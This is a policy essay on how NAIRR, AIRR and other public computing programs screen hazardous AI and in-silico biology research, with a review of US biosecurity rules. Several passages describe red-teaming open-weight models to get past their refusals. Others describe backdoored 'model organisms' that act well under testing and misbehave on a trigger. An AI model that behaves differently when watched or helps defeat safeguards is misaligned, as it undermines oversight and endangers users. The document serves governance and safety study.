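# How Public Research Computing Programs Should Review Dangerous-Capability Research

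## Public research computing and the hazardous work it can support

Public research computing programs give scientists free time on government-funded supercomputers and AI clusters. Two of the best known are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR). Researchers use them to analyze lung scans, plan power grids and search for new materials. Some applicants, though, propose work that would produce something dangerous along the way, such as a language model that deceives its users, a tool that defeats another model's safeguards, or a biological model that could help someone design a pathogen. A hazardous artifact is a model, dataset, tool or result that could help someone cause serious harm if it left the project. Hazard review assesses what a project could release into the world and is separate from judging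 the quality of the science.

### Who hands out the machine time

An allocator is the body that decides who gets time on a publicly funded computing system. It measures that time in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor in use for one hour. Allocators seldom run the machines themselves. The university or laboratory that does is called the host facility, and it can see, limit or stop the jobs on the system. Georgia Tech (2026) took on this role in October, when it announced that it was opening Nexus, an AI supercomputer that NSF helped to fund, to researchers across the United States. In the UK, the *Expression of Interest* (2026) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued to find a site for its next machine makes the host responsible for the security and resilience of the service, while the ministry keeps the access policy. The person who approves a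 project therefore tends to work for a different organization from the person who could notice it going wrong.

A grant funder works differently because it gives money. In *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the philanthropic funder lets applicants who study the inner workings of AI models choose between funding and time on its own computing resources. The choice makes much difference to the control of hazardous work, because a researcher can spend a grant on rented chips that the funder never sees, and the funder's main recourse is to withhold the next payment. If the researcher uses the funder's machines instead, the funder can inspect a job and stop it the same afternoon.

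Commercial clouds can also switch off their machines, but they sell to any customer who pays and follows the terms of use. An allocator chooses projects on merit, so somebody reads a description of the research before it starts. The two models partly overlap in NAIRR. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes how firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources to the program, so a public body may approve a project that then runs on a company's hardware.

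It is unsettled how much academics depend on allocators. Nagar and Eaves argue that universities cannot afford enough chips. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* gives figures for 2024: Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, in the same week that Meta announced 350,000, and an academic with any access typically had between one and eight GPUs. But *Resource Democratization*, a survey of US AI researchers by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, challenges the popular account. According to the summary from CSET, the Georgetown University center where they worked, academics reported hardware use similar to industry's, and most did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for a company. However, they reported more often than industry researchers that their needs were outgrowing their access, and the heaviest users worried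 most.

British figures support the same conclusion. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Technopolis in which national facilities supplied just under a third of academic computing. Even that share may be too high, since the survey probably over-represents people who already use the national machines. A researcher whom an allocator turns away will often be able to find computing elsewhere.

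### The size of NAIRR and AIRR

NSF and the Department of Energy launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The first round of awards went to 35 projects, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run a single national portal, coordinate the public and private owners of the machines, and train and support users. Bruch does not list screening projects for hazards among the center's duties.

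AIRR is more concentrated. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia superchips in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel processors in Dawn, at Cambridge. DSIT has since helped fund another Cambridge machine, Zenith, and plans a cloud service. The government aims to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Much of the new capacity is due to come from a £750 million system that mixes several types of chip, with a first phase in early 2028 and full service in the 2029/30 financial year. Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that all of NAIRR was equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s, so Isambard-AI alone is about as large.

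Demand for these machines is catching up with their capacity. Salmon counts 414 AIRR projects from 43 universities in the program's initial phase, when capacity was still sufficient. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) later reported that the government-backed venture fund had received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU-hours in a year if every chip ran constantly.

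A single award is much smaller. AIRR's Gateway route, for newcomers, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and its Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000. The computation used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Nagar and Eaves's estimate implies that each H100 can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. The largest Innovator award would come to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' theoretical peak, though real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of peak. Leading companies use hundreds of times more computation on a new model.

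However, hazardous work rarely needs a new model. It can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 40 percent efficiency, that is about 40 GPU-hours, so the smallest AIRR award would be enough for about 250 such runs.

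### Three kinds of hazardous work

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to learn which attacks get past its safeguards, and how often. In a typical project, researchers take an open-weight model, generate inputs meant to make it answer requests it should refuse, score the replies and try again. Having the model's parameters helps a great deal, because researchers can calculate which changes to an input will push the model toward compliance instead of guessing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for outside testers of company models, who often can only send questions and read answers. Researchers who run an open-weight model on a research cluster normally have full access.

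When the work ends, the disk holds the successful prompts, the code that produced them, a log of harmful replies and sometimes a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. The prompts are the easiest to misuse because anyone with a chatbot account can paste one in. However, they become less useful once developers patch the weakness, and some work only on the model they were developed against.

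A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. A biological evaluation may test a general language model, which might coach a novice through laboratory steps, or a model trained on DNA or protein sequences, which might propose new ones. Both kinds of evaluation are in silico research, meaning biological research done entirely on computers. Their subject can still be very close to dual-use research of concern, the US policy term for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

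A good evaluation has to find the most a model can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that the guardrails on a released product can hide the underlying model's abilities, and that evaluators get a better estimate from "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse requests. Evaluators may also train the model further on relevant material to see how much it improves. More careful testing therefore leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model. The evaluator also holds expert-written questions, an answer key that is sensitive even if the model fails the test, transcripts in which the model got difficult steps right, and any sequences it generated. Far fewer people could exploit these materials than could exploit a jailbreak prompt, because most uses require a laboratory and training, but the harm could be far greater.

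A model organism is an AI model to which researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for people. Researchers might write training examples in which the model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test and misbehaves when it meets some trigger, such as a particular date. They might then apply ordinary safety training to see whether it removes the fault or only hides it, or give the model to colleagues who do not know what is wrong with it. Schmidt Sciences is supporting a similar competition for academics and nonprofits, in which red teams and blue teams compete over detecting deceptive reasoning, and the blue teams do not know in advance which deceptive behaviors to look for.

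Researchers disagree about how much such experiments prove. A fault that took heavy steering to install shows that deception is possible and gives researchers something to test detection methods on, but it is weak evidence that deception would arise by itself. The same artificiality limits the hazard. A small model that prints an insult when it sees a certain year is of no use to a criminal, but the training data, the trigger design and the notes on which faults survived safety training could be. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden fault in a model that other people will download and build on would find much of the work already done.

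### Three routes to harm

The most familiar hazard is theft or leak of the artifact. An intruder takes over a student's account, a collaborator copies a folder, or somebody uploads the wrong version of a model to a public site. Once a copy of a model is circulating, nobody can recall it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can retrain models and inspect their safety filters will learn about harmful capabilities, ways around safeguards and weaknesses in the filters, and that this knowledge could help adversaries if it leaked. They add that an evaluator could misuse it deliberately, so keeping outsiders out is not enough. The host facility holds most of the controls against these risks.

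A paper can spread harmful knowledge even if nothing is stolen. If it explains how to strip a model's safeguards, a competent reader can repeat the procedure on another open-weight model, however well the host guarded the original. The hazard depends on marginal risk, the harm an artifact adds beyond what people can already do without it. Another jailbreak adds almost nothing if anyone can already remove the model's refusals, but a first working method for restoring a biological ability that developers had removed may add a lot.

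The NAIRR Pilot's first call required that "all project results must be open and publishable." That condition is sensible for public money, but it makes hazardous results harder for the program to handle because it leaves little room for managed access, which means sharing an artifact only with approved people, under conditions, instead of publishing or destroying it.

A project can cause harm during the run, before anyone has stolen or published anything. This risk mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands. If a team tests an agent's hacking ability on a machine with an open internet connection, the agent may attack a real server instead of the practice target. On a shared cluster, it might also reach other users' files. Deleting the model afterwards would not undo the harm. A biological model that only outputs sequences poses little danger during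 the run, since somebody still has to order the DNA and do the laboratory work, but the risk from its theft or publication can still be high.

### Why allocators cannot simply refuse

NAIRR could hardly turn away proposals for hazardous research, because its first call asked for them. *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (Dillon, 2024) announced the call in January 2024, for projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI." The organizers' examples included testing and evaluating AI systems and reducing the vulnerability of models to "families of adversarial attacks." Health, the environment and education came second. A researcher cannot measure a model's resistance to an attack without carrying out the attack, so a rule that allowed defensive work but not offensive work would exclude nearly all of this research.

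The emphasis later weakened but did not disappear. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one focus area among many in the broader call that opened in May 2024. Bruch still lists interpretability, security and trust as one of the program's goals in 2026. In June 2026, NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called on universities to study how AI can keep working as intended under deliberate attack. An allocator that declined the resulting proposals would be working against its own sponsor.

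Refusal would also protect less than it seems to. Forty GPU-hours cost little on a commercial cloud, so refusing a small project mostly moves the work to a provider where no reviewer will read the research plan. Refusal would do more to stop projects that need tens of thousands of hours, which few academics could pay for themselves. A ban on safety research would also miss some hazardous artifacts. The start-ups that applied to Sovereign AI for AIRR time are building cybersecurity tools, drug discovery platforms and frontier AI models, and a company that trains a model to design better drugs may produce one that can also design toxins, without describing its work as dangerous.

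## What allocators check today

A university team might want a few hundred GPU-hours to retrain an open-weight model on virology papers and measure how much more the retrained model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The results could help developers decide which material to keep out of their training data, but the team would also end up with a model that has more virology knowledge than the one it downloaded. Reviewers at each of the main public programs would examine closely whether the team needed the machine and could use it well, but few of the published criteria would lead them to ask what happens to the model afterwards.

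### A proposal to NAIRR

The team would have up to three pages for its proposal. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a training talk for applicants, recommends about a page on the scientific goal, with a timetable and a plan for publishing the results, and another on the computing and storage the project needs. The rest covers technical support and the team's experience. Applicants can submit at any time, and proposals submitted by the 15th normally enter that month's review. At least two reviewers read each proposal. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants usually learn the outcome by the end of the following month. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for a decision, plus one to three weeks before the team can start work on the machine.

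Reviewers apply six criteria. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible and whether the work needs NAIRR's resources. They also judge the team's experience and its estimate of how much computing it will use. In August 2026, the grant-listing site Granted AI reproduced call text with the same six criteria in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Operations Center (NAIRR-OC)*. They differ little from those the NAIRR Pilot used for its first call in 2024.

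None of the six criteria is about hazards. The virology team could score well on all of them, since the focus areas include AI security and trust, and Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking models' capabilities as an example of a suitable project. A reviewer can still raise a concern that no criterion covers, and program staff may run checks they do not publish. But a reviewer who raises such a concern has no agreed standard to apply and will often lack the facts, because applicants have no reason to use part of their three pages to say where they will store a model or who will be able to copy it.

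NAIRR does ask about some legal restrictions. Applicants must declare export-controlled code, meaning software they can't legally send to certain countries or people without a license. They must also declare proprietary data, private health information, and material covered by ITAR, the US rules on military technology. Some federal facilities also require applicants to state team members' citizenship. NAIRR needs these answers to place a project on a suitable machine, and most of them concern material the team brings. The virology team, which brings published papers and a free model, could truthfully declare no restrictions, even though the model it trains may be more sensitive than anything it uploads.

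Proposals that pass peer review go to a matching committee, which includes a representative from every organization that supplies resources. The committee's published task is currently to find a machine that suits the project and has time available. The committee is also a natural place to ask about hazards because the people who run the machines first see the project there, and particularly because NAIRR leaves privacy and security protections to each provider, and these vary.

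Companies also sit on these committees. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the firms that contribute access to their models, and applicants who don't want these firms to see a proposal can request only government-funded resources. A team that plans to attack a company's model may have good reason to choose this option, but it loses the reviewers who know that model best. The remaining reviewers can't easily consult someone else, because Granted AI's copy of the call includes a confidentiality agreement that bars reviewers and committee members from sharing a proposal's contents. A computer scientist with doubts about the virology project couldn't forward it to a biosecurity specialist, so NAIRR would have to bring one in.

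Dahan and colleagues describe a quicker route that opened recently, called Start-Up projects, which last up to three months and use a single resource. The applicant fills in an online form, may attach a one-page explanation, and gets a review within two weeks. NAIRR intends these projects for testing software and estimating the needs of a larger project. However, 40 GPU-hours can be enough to retrain a large model, so a team might complete the hazardous part of its work as a "test" before anyone reads a full proposal.

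Reporting is unlikely to catch such a project in time. Teams with full awards send NAIRR a few paragraphs after one month and again after six months, then a three-page final report. A team could finish the model and copy it elsewhere weeks before the first update.

### AIRR's Gateway route and its larger calls

In the UK, the virology team would probably start with AIRR's Gateway route, which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, describes in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. One member of a delivery team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade gives each application a "light touch review." UKRI makes awards every two weeks and aims to have researchers on the machine about a month after they apply. Successful applicants must use their GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith within three months.

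The reviewer scores an application on three points: its fit with AIRR and the novelty of its use of AI, the value of its expected outputs, and its support for government priorities such as the industrial strategy. None of the published scoring criteria covers hazards. Applicants also upload a document on compliance, costs and past subsidies. Assessors do not score this document, so any security check based on it would be separate from the ranking. UKRI also expects projects to follow its trusted research principles, which cover due diligence on collaborators in the UK and abroad.

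The reviewer's scores place each application in one of three tiers. UKRI gives computing time to the top tier first, favoring people who have not used AIRR before, and then to the middle tier until the time runs out. When a tier has more good applications than the machines can run, UKRI uses partial randomization, in effect a lottery. This is sensible for small awards, because a single reviewer cannot reliably rank dozens of decent proposals, and debating each one at length would take more effort than a small award justifies. But if the virology model and a model of crop yields reach the same tier, they have the same chance in the lottery, so a hazard check has to come before the draw.

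Gateway's rules also make it possible to split a project across several applications. UKRI sets no limit on how many applications one researcher can make, as long as each stands alone. A researcher who has used more than 90 percent of an award can request a further 50 percent. Someone could gather the training data under one award, retrain the model under a second and test it under a third. Each application might look harmless to a reviewer who had not seen the others.

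AIRR's larger awards receive more scrutiny. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a government call open for a month from 21 November, offered awards of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours for AI in science. An independent panel of AI researchers, other scientists and supercomputing experts assessed the applications. Three of its four criteria covered scientific ambition, fit with the priority areas and the need for more computing, and the fourth was "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations."

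That criterion clearly allows a panelist to ask about misuse, which matters because the priority areas included engineering biology, the design of biological parts and organisms. But the published call does not say what the criterion covers. One applicant might describe how a model could help design toxins and who would have access to it, while another might write a paragraph about patient consent, and both could believe they had answered. The call also did not list specialists in biosecurity or AI misuse among the kinds of expert on the panel, although some of the panel's scientists may have had that knowledge.

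AIRR therefore published an ethics criterion for awards 20 to 100 times the size of a Gateway award, and none for Gateway itself. Scaling review to award size is a reasonable way to protect public money, since a larger award displaces more of other people's research, but size is a poor guide to danger. The virology team's retraining run might need 1/25,000 of the largest award, so it would get the lighter review.

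### What an Isambard-AI user signs

After UKRI approval, each person must still accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* before using Isambard-AI. Clicking to accept creates a contract between the university and the user's own institution. The user, who in a typical laboratory may be a doctoral student, also confirms that they have the authority to make that contract.

The contract puts most of the responsibility for security on users. The user is "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and the trusted research principles, including for the project's outputs and for everyone who gets access to the system. Bristol relies on users' answers in any due diligence assessment, and users may exchange data only with locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved. They may not run work above OFFICIAL, the lowest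 British security classification. More sensitive material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is allowed if users protect it themselves, and Bristol warns them that the facility will not apply the controls automatically.

These laws cover only part of the problem. Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technical information, mostly across borders, and the National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine acquisitions of sensitive companies and assets. If the virology team were entirely British, sold nothing and sent nothing abroad, it could comply with both and still produce a model that would be dangerous if stolen. A team with a legal duty might not recognize it, since AI researchers seldom have training in export law.

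Bristol also prohibits users from sending malicious software, trying to break the system's security, or using the system for illegal or immoral purposes, which the university says include terrorism and menacing or abusive behavior. The terms contain no explicit exception for a red team that collects thousands of threatening replies from a chatbot in order to fix it. A sensible administrator would see that such a team is not threatening anybody, but a cautious team would want written confirmation before it started.

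The university has strong powers if something goes wrong. It can suspend a user who appears to be breaking the terms, and can halt a running program when necessary to protect the system, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. It can close an account whose use poses a security risk to "any third party," which could include people whom a stolen model might endanger. Users must also give the university information about their data and results when it reasonably asks in order to check compliance, so Bristol could question the virology team at any point. But the terms do not require it to look for hazardous projects, and its staff would need some reason to pick out this one from hundreds of others.

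Bristol's terms limit its own liability to £1,000 in most cases and require the user's institution to cover third-party claims that arise from its use of the machine. A university that understood this might want to review hazardous projects before its staff or students accept the terms, but it can do so only if someone in its administration knows that they are signing up.

The grant that paid for the University of Bristol's AI supercomputer includes an ethics clause. An excerpt in the university's *Schedule 1* makes the university and its funder jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues in "the Project" and getting approval from the relevant body before the work begins. The grant defines the Project as buying, supporting and running the computer, and expressly excludes what users do with it. If the clause covered users' research, it would amount to something like hazard review. The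 same document lists AI safety research first among the computer's purposes, but the duty to seek approval doesn't extend to safety researchers' experiments.

### Rules on weapons, software and people

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has the most direct rule about weapons. Its INCITE program gives researchers time on two of the world's largest supercomputers, Frontier, which is run by the OLCF facility at Oak Ridge, and Aurora at Argonne. OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) invited applications from universities, government laboratories and industry by 15 June 2026. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, awards for 2027 should range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. A Frontier node holds four graphics processors, so even the smallest award there would be about 2 million GPU-hours.

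INCITE (2026) requires work too demanding for any other machine, so the virology team would not qualify, but a group that wanted to train a large biological model from scratch might. A panel of scientists would review the group's 15-page project narrative for merit, joined by a separate data and AI panel where appropriate. The published criteria cover scientific impact and the need for such a powerful computer, but not hazards, though projects also need DOE's approval.

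The form also asks about proprietary and sensitive information and about export control. OLCF's guidance makes the lead researcher responsible for knowing whether a project "uses or generates" sensitive information. This wording suits hazardous research better than NAIRR's request for existing restrictions, because it covers results as well as inputs. OLCF also forbids storing or handling national security information on its systems, which it defines to include the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

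A rule against weapons work will stop an applicant who openly proposes it, and gives the facility clear grounds to expel one who hides it. The rule is less clear about defensive research. Taken literally, it could ban the answer key for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, though it may not be intended to. The researcher has to make the first judgment, and has an obvious interest in deciding that the work is allowed.

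Another DOE facility, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, has a prohibition broad enough to block some defensive work. Its 2019 appropriate use policy bans any military or defense use and forbids users to intentionally introduce or run malicious software. A team measuring whether an AI agent can write a working computer virus would break the malware rule if it ran the virus, even inside a sealed test environment. NERSC also requires users to get written approval before they store information, software or data that needs additional controls. Its examples are legal categories such as export-controlled software and health records, but a hazardous model could reasonably go through the same process. NERSC actively monitors its systems, so it has a better chance than most of noticing when a project departs from its plan.

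NSF's ACCESS program allocates time on many American university supercomputers, including some that serve NAIRR. Its checks focus on the people using the machines. Users must accept ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) when they register and again every 12 months. They agree to use the machines lawfully, stay within their approved project's goals, and work out for themselves which export controls apply. Each project's lead researcher must vet the other members. In October 2025, ACCESS (2025) also excluded anyone associated with a state sponsor of terrorism or with organizations on several US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

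Checks on people are worth having for hazardous projects, because they make it harder for a hostile government to place someone where they could copy a model. They don't stop a well-meaning researcher from uploading the wrong file or publishing too much. The virology team could pass all of them without describing its experiment. ACCESS could end the team's access if it later found that the team had departed from its approved project, but a team that did exactly what it proposed would not have broken the policy.

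EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, announces a focus on ethical AI, including large language models, in its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. They may consider misuse under one of these headings, but neither ethics nor misuse is a criterion of its own. The 2026 deadlines fell roughly every two months, with access promised within a month of each. Awards last six months and go to successful proposals in the order they arrived. As with AIRR's lottery, this order does not depend on hazard, so a concern about misuse can affect the outcome only earlier, when reviewers decide whether a proposal passes.

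### The Task Force's ethics board and the new operations center

The task force that Congress created to plan how NAIRR should run recommended more oversight. In its final report, published in January 2023, it proposed an Ethics Advisory Board and asked that reviewers consider privacy and civil rights when assessing proposals. These recommendations mainly addressed concerns about surveillance, biased data and the treatment of people whose records researchers might use. A board focused on those concerns might not have known how to handle a virology model, but it would have given NAIRR somewhere to send a proposal that worried a reviewer, and a reason to ask applicants about harm.

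The pilot opened a year later, and its published procedures included neither the board nor the criteria. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for an organization to run the permanent program, describes the pilot's governance as "light-weight." There was a fair case for starting that way, since NSF was assembling machines and services from more than a dozen agencies and over two dozen private partners, and a new board might have delayed the first awards by months. That case is weaker for a permanent program with a five-year budget.

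In its call, NSF asks the new operations center to set security requirements for users, partners and resources, and wants the center's leaders to include people with experience in cybersecurity and research security. It also asks for a forum where users elect their own board and give feedback on the service. NSF says it may form an advisory board for all of NAIRR, but does not promise one or give it an ethics role. The center's listed milestones do not include an ethics board or a hazard review. The milestones would not prevent the center from adding either, and its duty to set security requirements would be a reasonable basis for doing so.

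The measures of success that NSF suggests could discourage careful review. They include the number of users, the states they come from, patents, start-ups and papers at leading AI conferences. A center that turned away a dangerous project, or spent three weeks making it safer, would gain nothing on these measures and might score slightly lower. NSF lets the center propose other measures, which could include how many projects reviewers referred to a specialist and how long each referral took.

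The timetable offers an opportunity. Separate teams now run NAIRR's allocations. Within 12 months of its award, the center must submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support. It may keep the existing teams, replace them or combine the two approaches. Any handover must last at least six months after NSF approves it, and the transition should be complete within 24 months. Bruch announced the award on 1 September 2026. If the deadlines run from that date, the plan is due around September 2027 and the new arrangements should be in place around September 2028.

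The center will have to build a new application system, and adding a hazard question during the redesign would be much easier than adding one afterwards. Dahan, who explained the current procedure to applicants, is one of the center's leaders. More places will also probably need consistent rules, because NSF wants the center to coordinate with a new program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs.

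### The programs compared

In the table, "none" means the published criteria or policy contain no question about ethics or hazards. Staff and reviewers may still check these issues.

| Program or route | Review and timing | Ethics or hazard question | Security questions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research requests | Two or more peer reviewers, then a matching committee; monthly cycle | None | Export-controlled code, military technology, health data; citizenship at some facilities |
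| AIRR Gateway | One staff member, then partial randomization; every two weeks | None | Trusted research principles; Bristol's access terms for projects on Isambard-AI |
| AIRR's 2025 AI for Science call | Independent panel; applications open for one month | "Ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" | Bristol's access terms for projects on Isambard-AI |
| INCITE | Scientific panels and DOE approval; June deadline for the following year | None | Sensitive information and export control; Oak Ridge bans weapons design and development |
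| EuroHPC AI for Science | Technical and peer review; deadlines about every two months | None, although the call has a focus on "ethical" AI | EuroHPC sets out applicants' obligations in separate documents |
| ACCESS | Users accept the policy at registration and every 12 months | None | Lawful use, export control, vetting by the lead researcher, exclusion of people tied to listed organizations |

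## What biosecurity rules require, and why computer-only work falls outside them

US agencies have screened life-science projects for possible misuse since 2012, so an allocator that wanted to ask applicants about hazards could build on existing practice. However, the biosecurity rules almost certainly do not cover the virology team, because the current US policy restricts work with biological agents and the team would have only a language model and a collection of papers.

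### From lists of pathogens to lists of outcomes

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the rules to a 2004 National Research Council report that recommended ways to review "experiments of concern." A 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern set out how federal agencies should check the research they fund, and a 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. Both applied only to certain experiments with specified agents and toxins, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A biologist could check a project against the list fairly easily, but the policies did not cover dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms.

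A separate debate concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of this research is routine, but in late 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published guidance that let agencies support some of this work again if they reviewed it first, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then adopted its own framework. According to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from the department's preparedness office, the framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that someone had made more transmissible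 or virulent. It did not cover pathogens found in nature, however dangerous.

In 2024 the Biden administration merged the dual-use and enhanced-pathogen rules into one policy with two categories. The policy also lengthened the list of agents subject to dual-use review. According to NIH, the main US funder of medical research, the new list would include all the toxins and pathogens under the strictest federal controls. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), Britschgi, a journalist at the magazine Reason, writes that the new administration had already suspended the policy in January. Gillum and colleagues instead write that Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May, rescinded it. On either account, the policy ended too early for anyone to judge how well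 it worked.

The order told funders to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave OSTP until early September 2025 to write a replacement policy, which arrived more than ten months late. In the meantime, NIH had to apply the order's definition itself. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred new applications for such research two days after the order, and in July NIH suspended 40 existing projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, while campaigners for tighter rules objected that the list contained almost no research on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, told Britschgi that the staff in charge of virology grants had not reported their riskiest projects. An allocator that asks its reviewers to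 flag "dangerous" work without defining the term could end up with a similar list.

### The four projects reviewed under the 2017 framework

The HHS review group examined only four projects while the 2017 framework was active, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcome of each. Two studied how bird flu viruses spread. They had passed peer review in 2013 but lost funding for their disputed experiments in the 2014 pause. The group found no safer method that would answer the same question equally well, and in 2018 or 2019 it approved both projects with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019. The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group refused to approve the enhanced-pathogen work in either. The institute funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 project.

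According to ASPR, the panel changed two projects and rejected the dangerous part of two more, so Britschgi overstates the case in writing that it let almost all of the experiments proceed without modification. Critics have a stronger case about the projects the panel never saw. NIH and its institutes chose which projects to refer, and they also wanted to fund the research. Britschgi reports that NIH never sent the panel the experiments it was funding on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which critics say the panel should have reviewed.

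The framework's wording gave funders a lot of discretion. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found it unclear how HHS reviewed proposals, and identified gaps in what the policy covered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO asked HHS to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" so that different officials would refer the same kinds of project. HHS had not done so by December 2025. The government's biosecurity advisers also thought the definition was too narrow. Their draft report warned that focusing on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could miss some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

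Defenders can reply that a special panel should see few projects because ordinary grant review deals with the rest. GAO's 2026 report partly supports them. It found that HHS agencies generally assess the risks of pathogen research and the proposed precautions, and can decline to fund a project whose risks they can't reduce. But HHS shares its figures on higher-risk projects with other federal bodies and not with the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the four were most of the serious cases or a small fraction of them. The record does show that a panel can improve or stop a project once it has the proposal, but the harder task for an allocator is making sure the right proposals reach the panel.

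### What the July 2026 policy covers

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced all the earlier policies. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for research abroad that involves foreign "entities of concern." The older rules mostly started from a list of pathogens. The new one starts from what the research might produce, and it covers work with any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

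1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
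6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; or
7. producing an agent that is extinct or eradicated, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

To fall under the ban, research must involve an outcome on the list and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses to farming. Researchers often need to make a harmless laboratory bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, and the second condition should keep most of this work out of the ban.

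The policy also defines a wider category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after an outside review. It covers projects in which relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood." An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy gives no figures for "non-trivial" or for the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban, so two careful biologists could classify the same experiment differently.

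### Who has to vouch for a project

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must judge whether the project falls into either category and attest to that judgment in writing. If it might fall into one, they work with a review committee at their institution on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. If the funder is seriously considering the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

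The institution also appoints an official who certifies that every application is accurate, and it attests that somebody has checked the proposal and that the researcher's answers are correct. The funding agency then reads the attestations and looks for risky projects that both the researcher and the institution missed.

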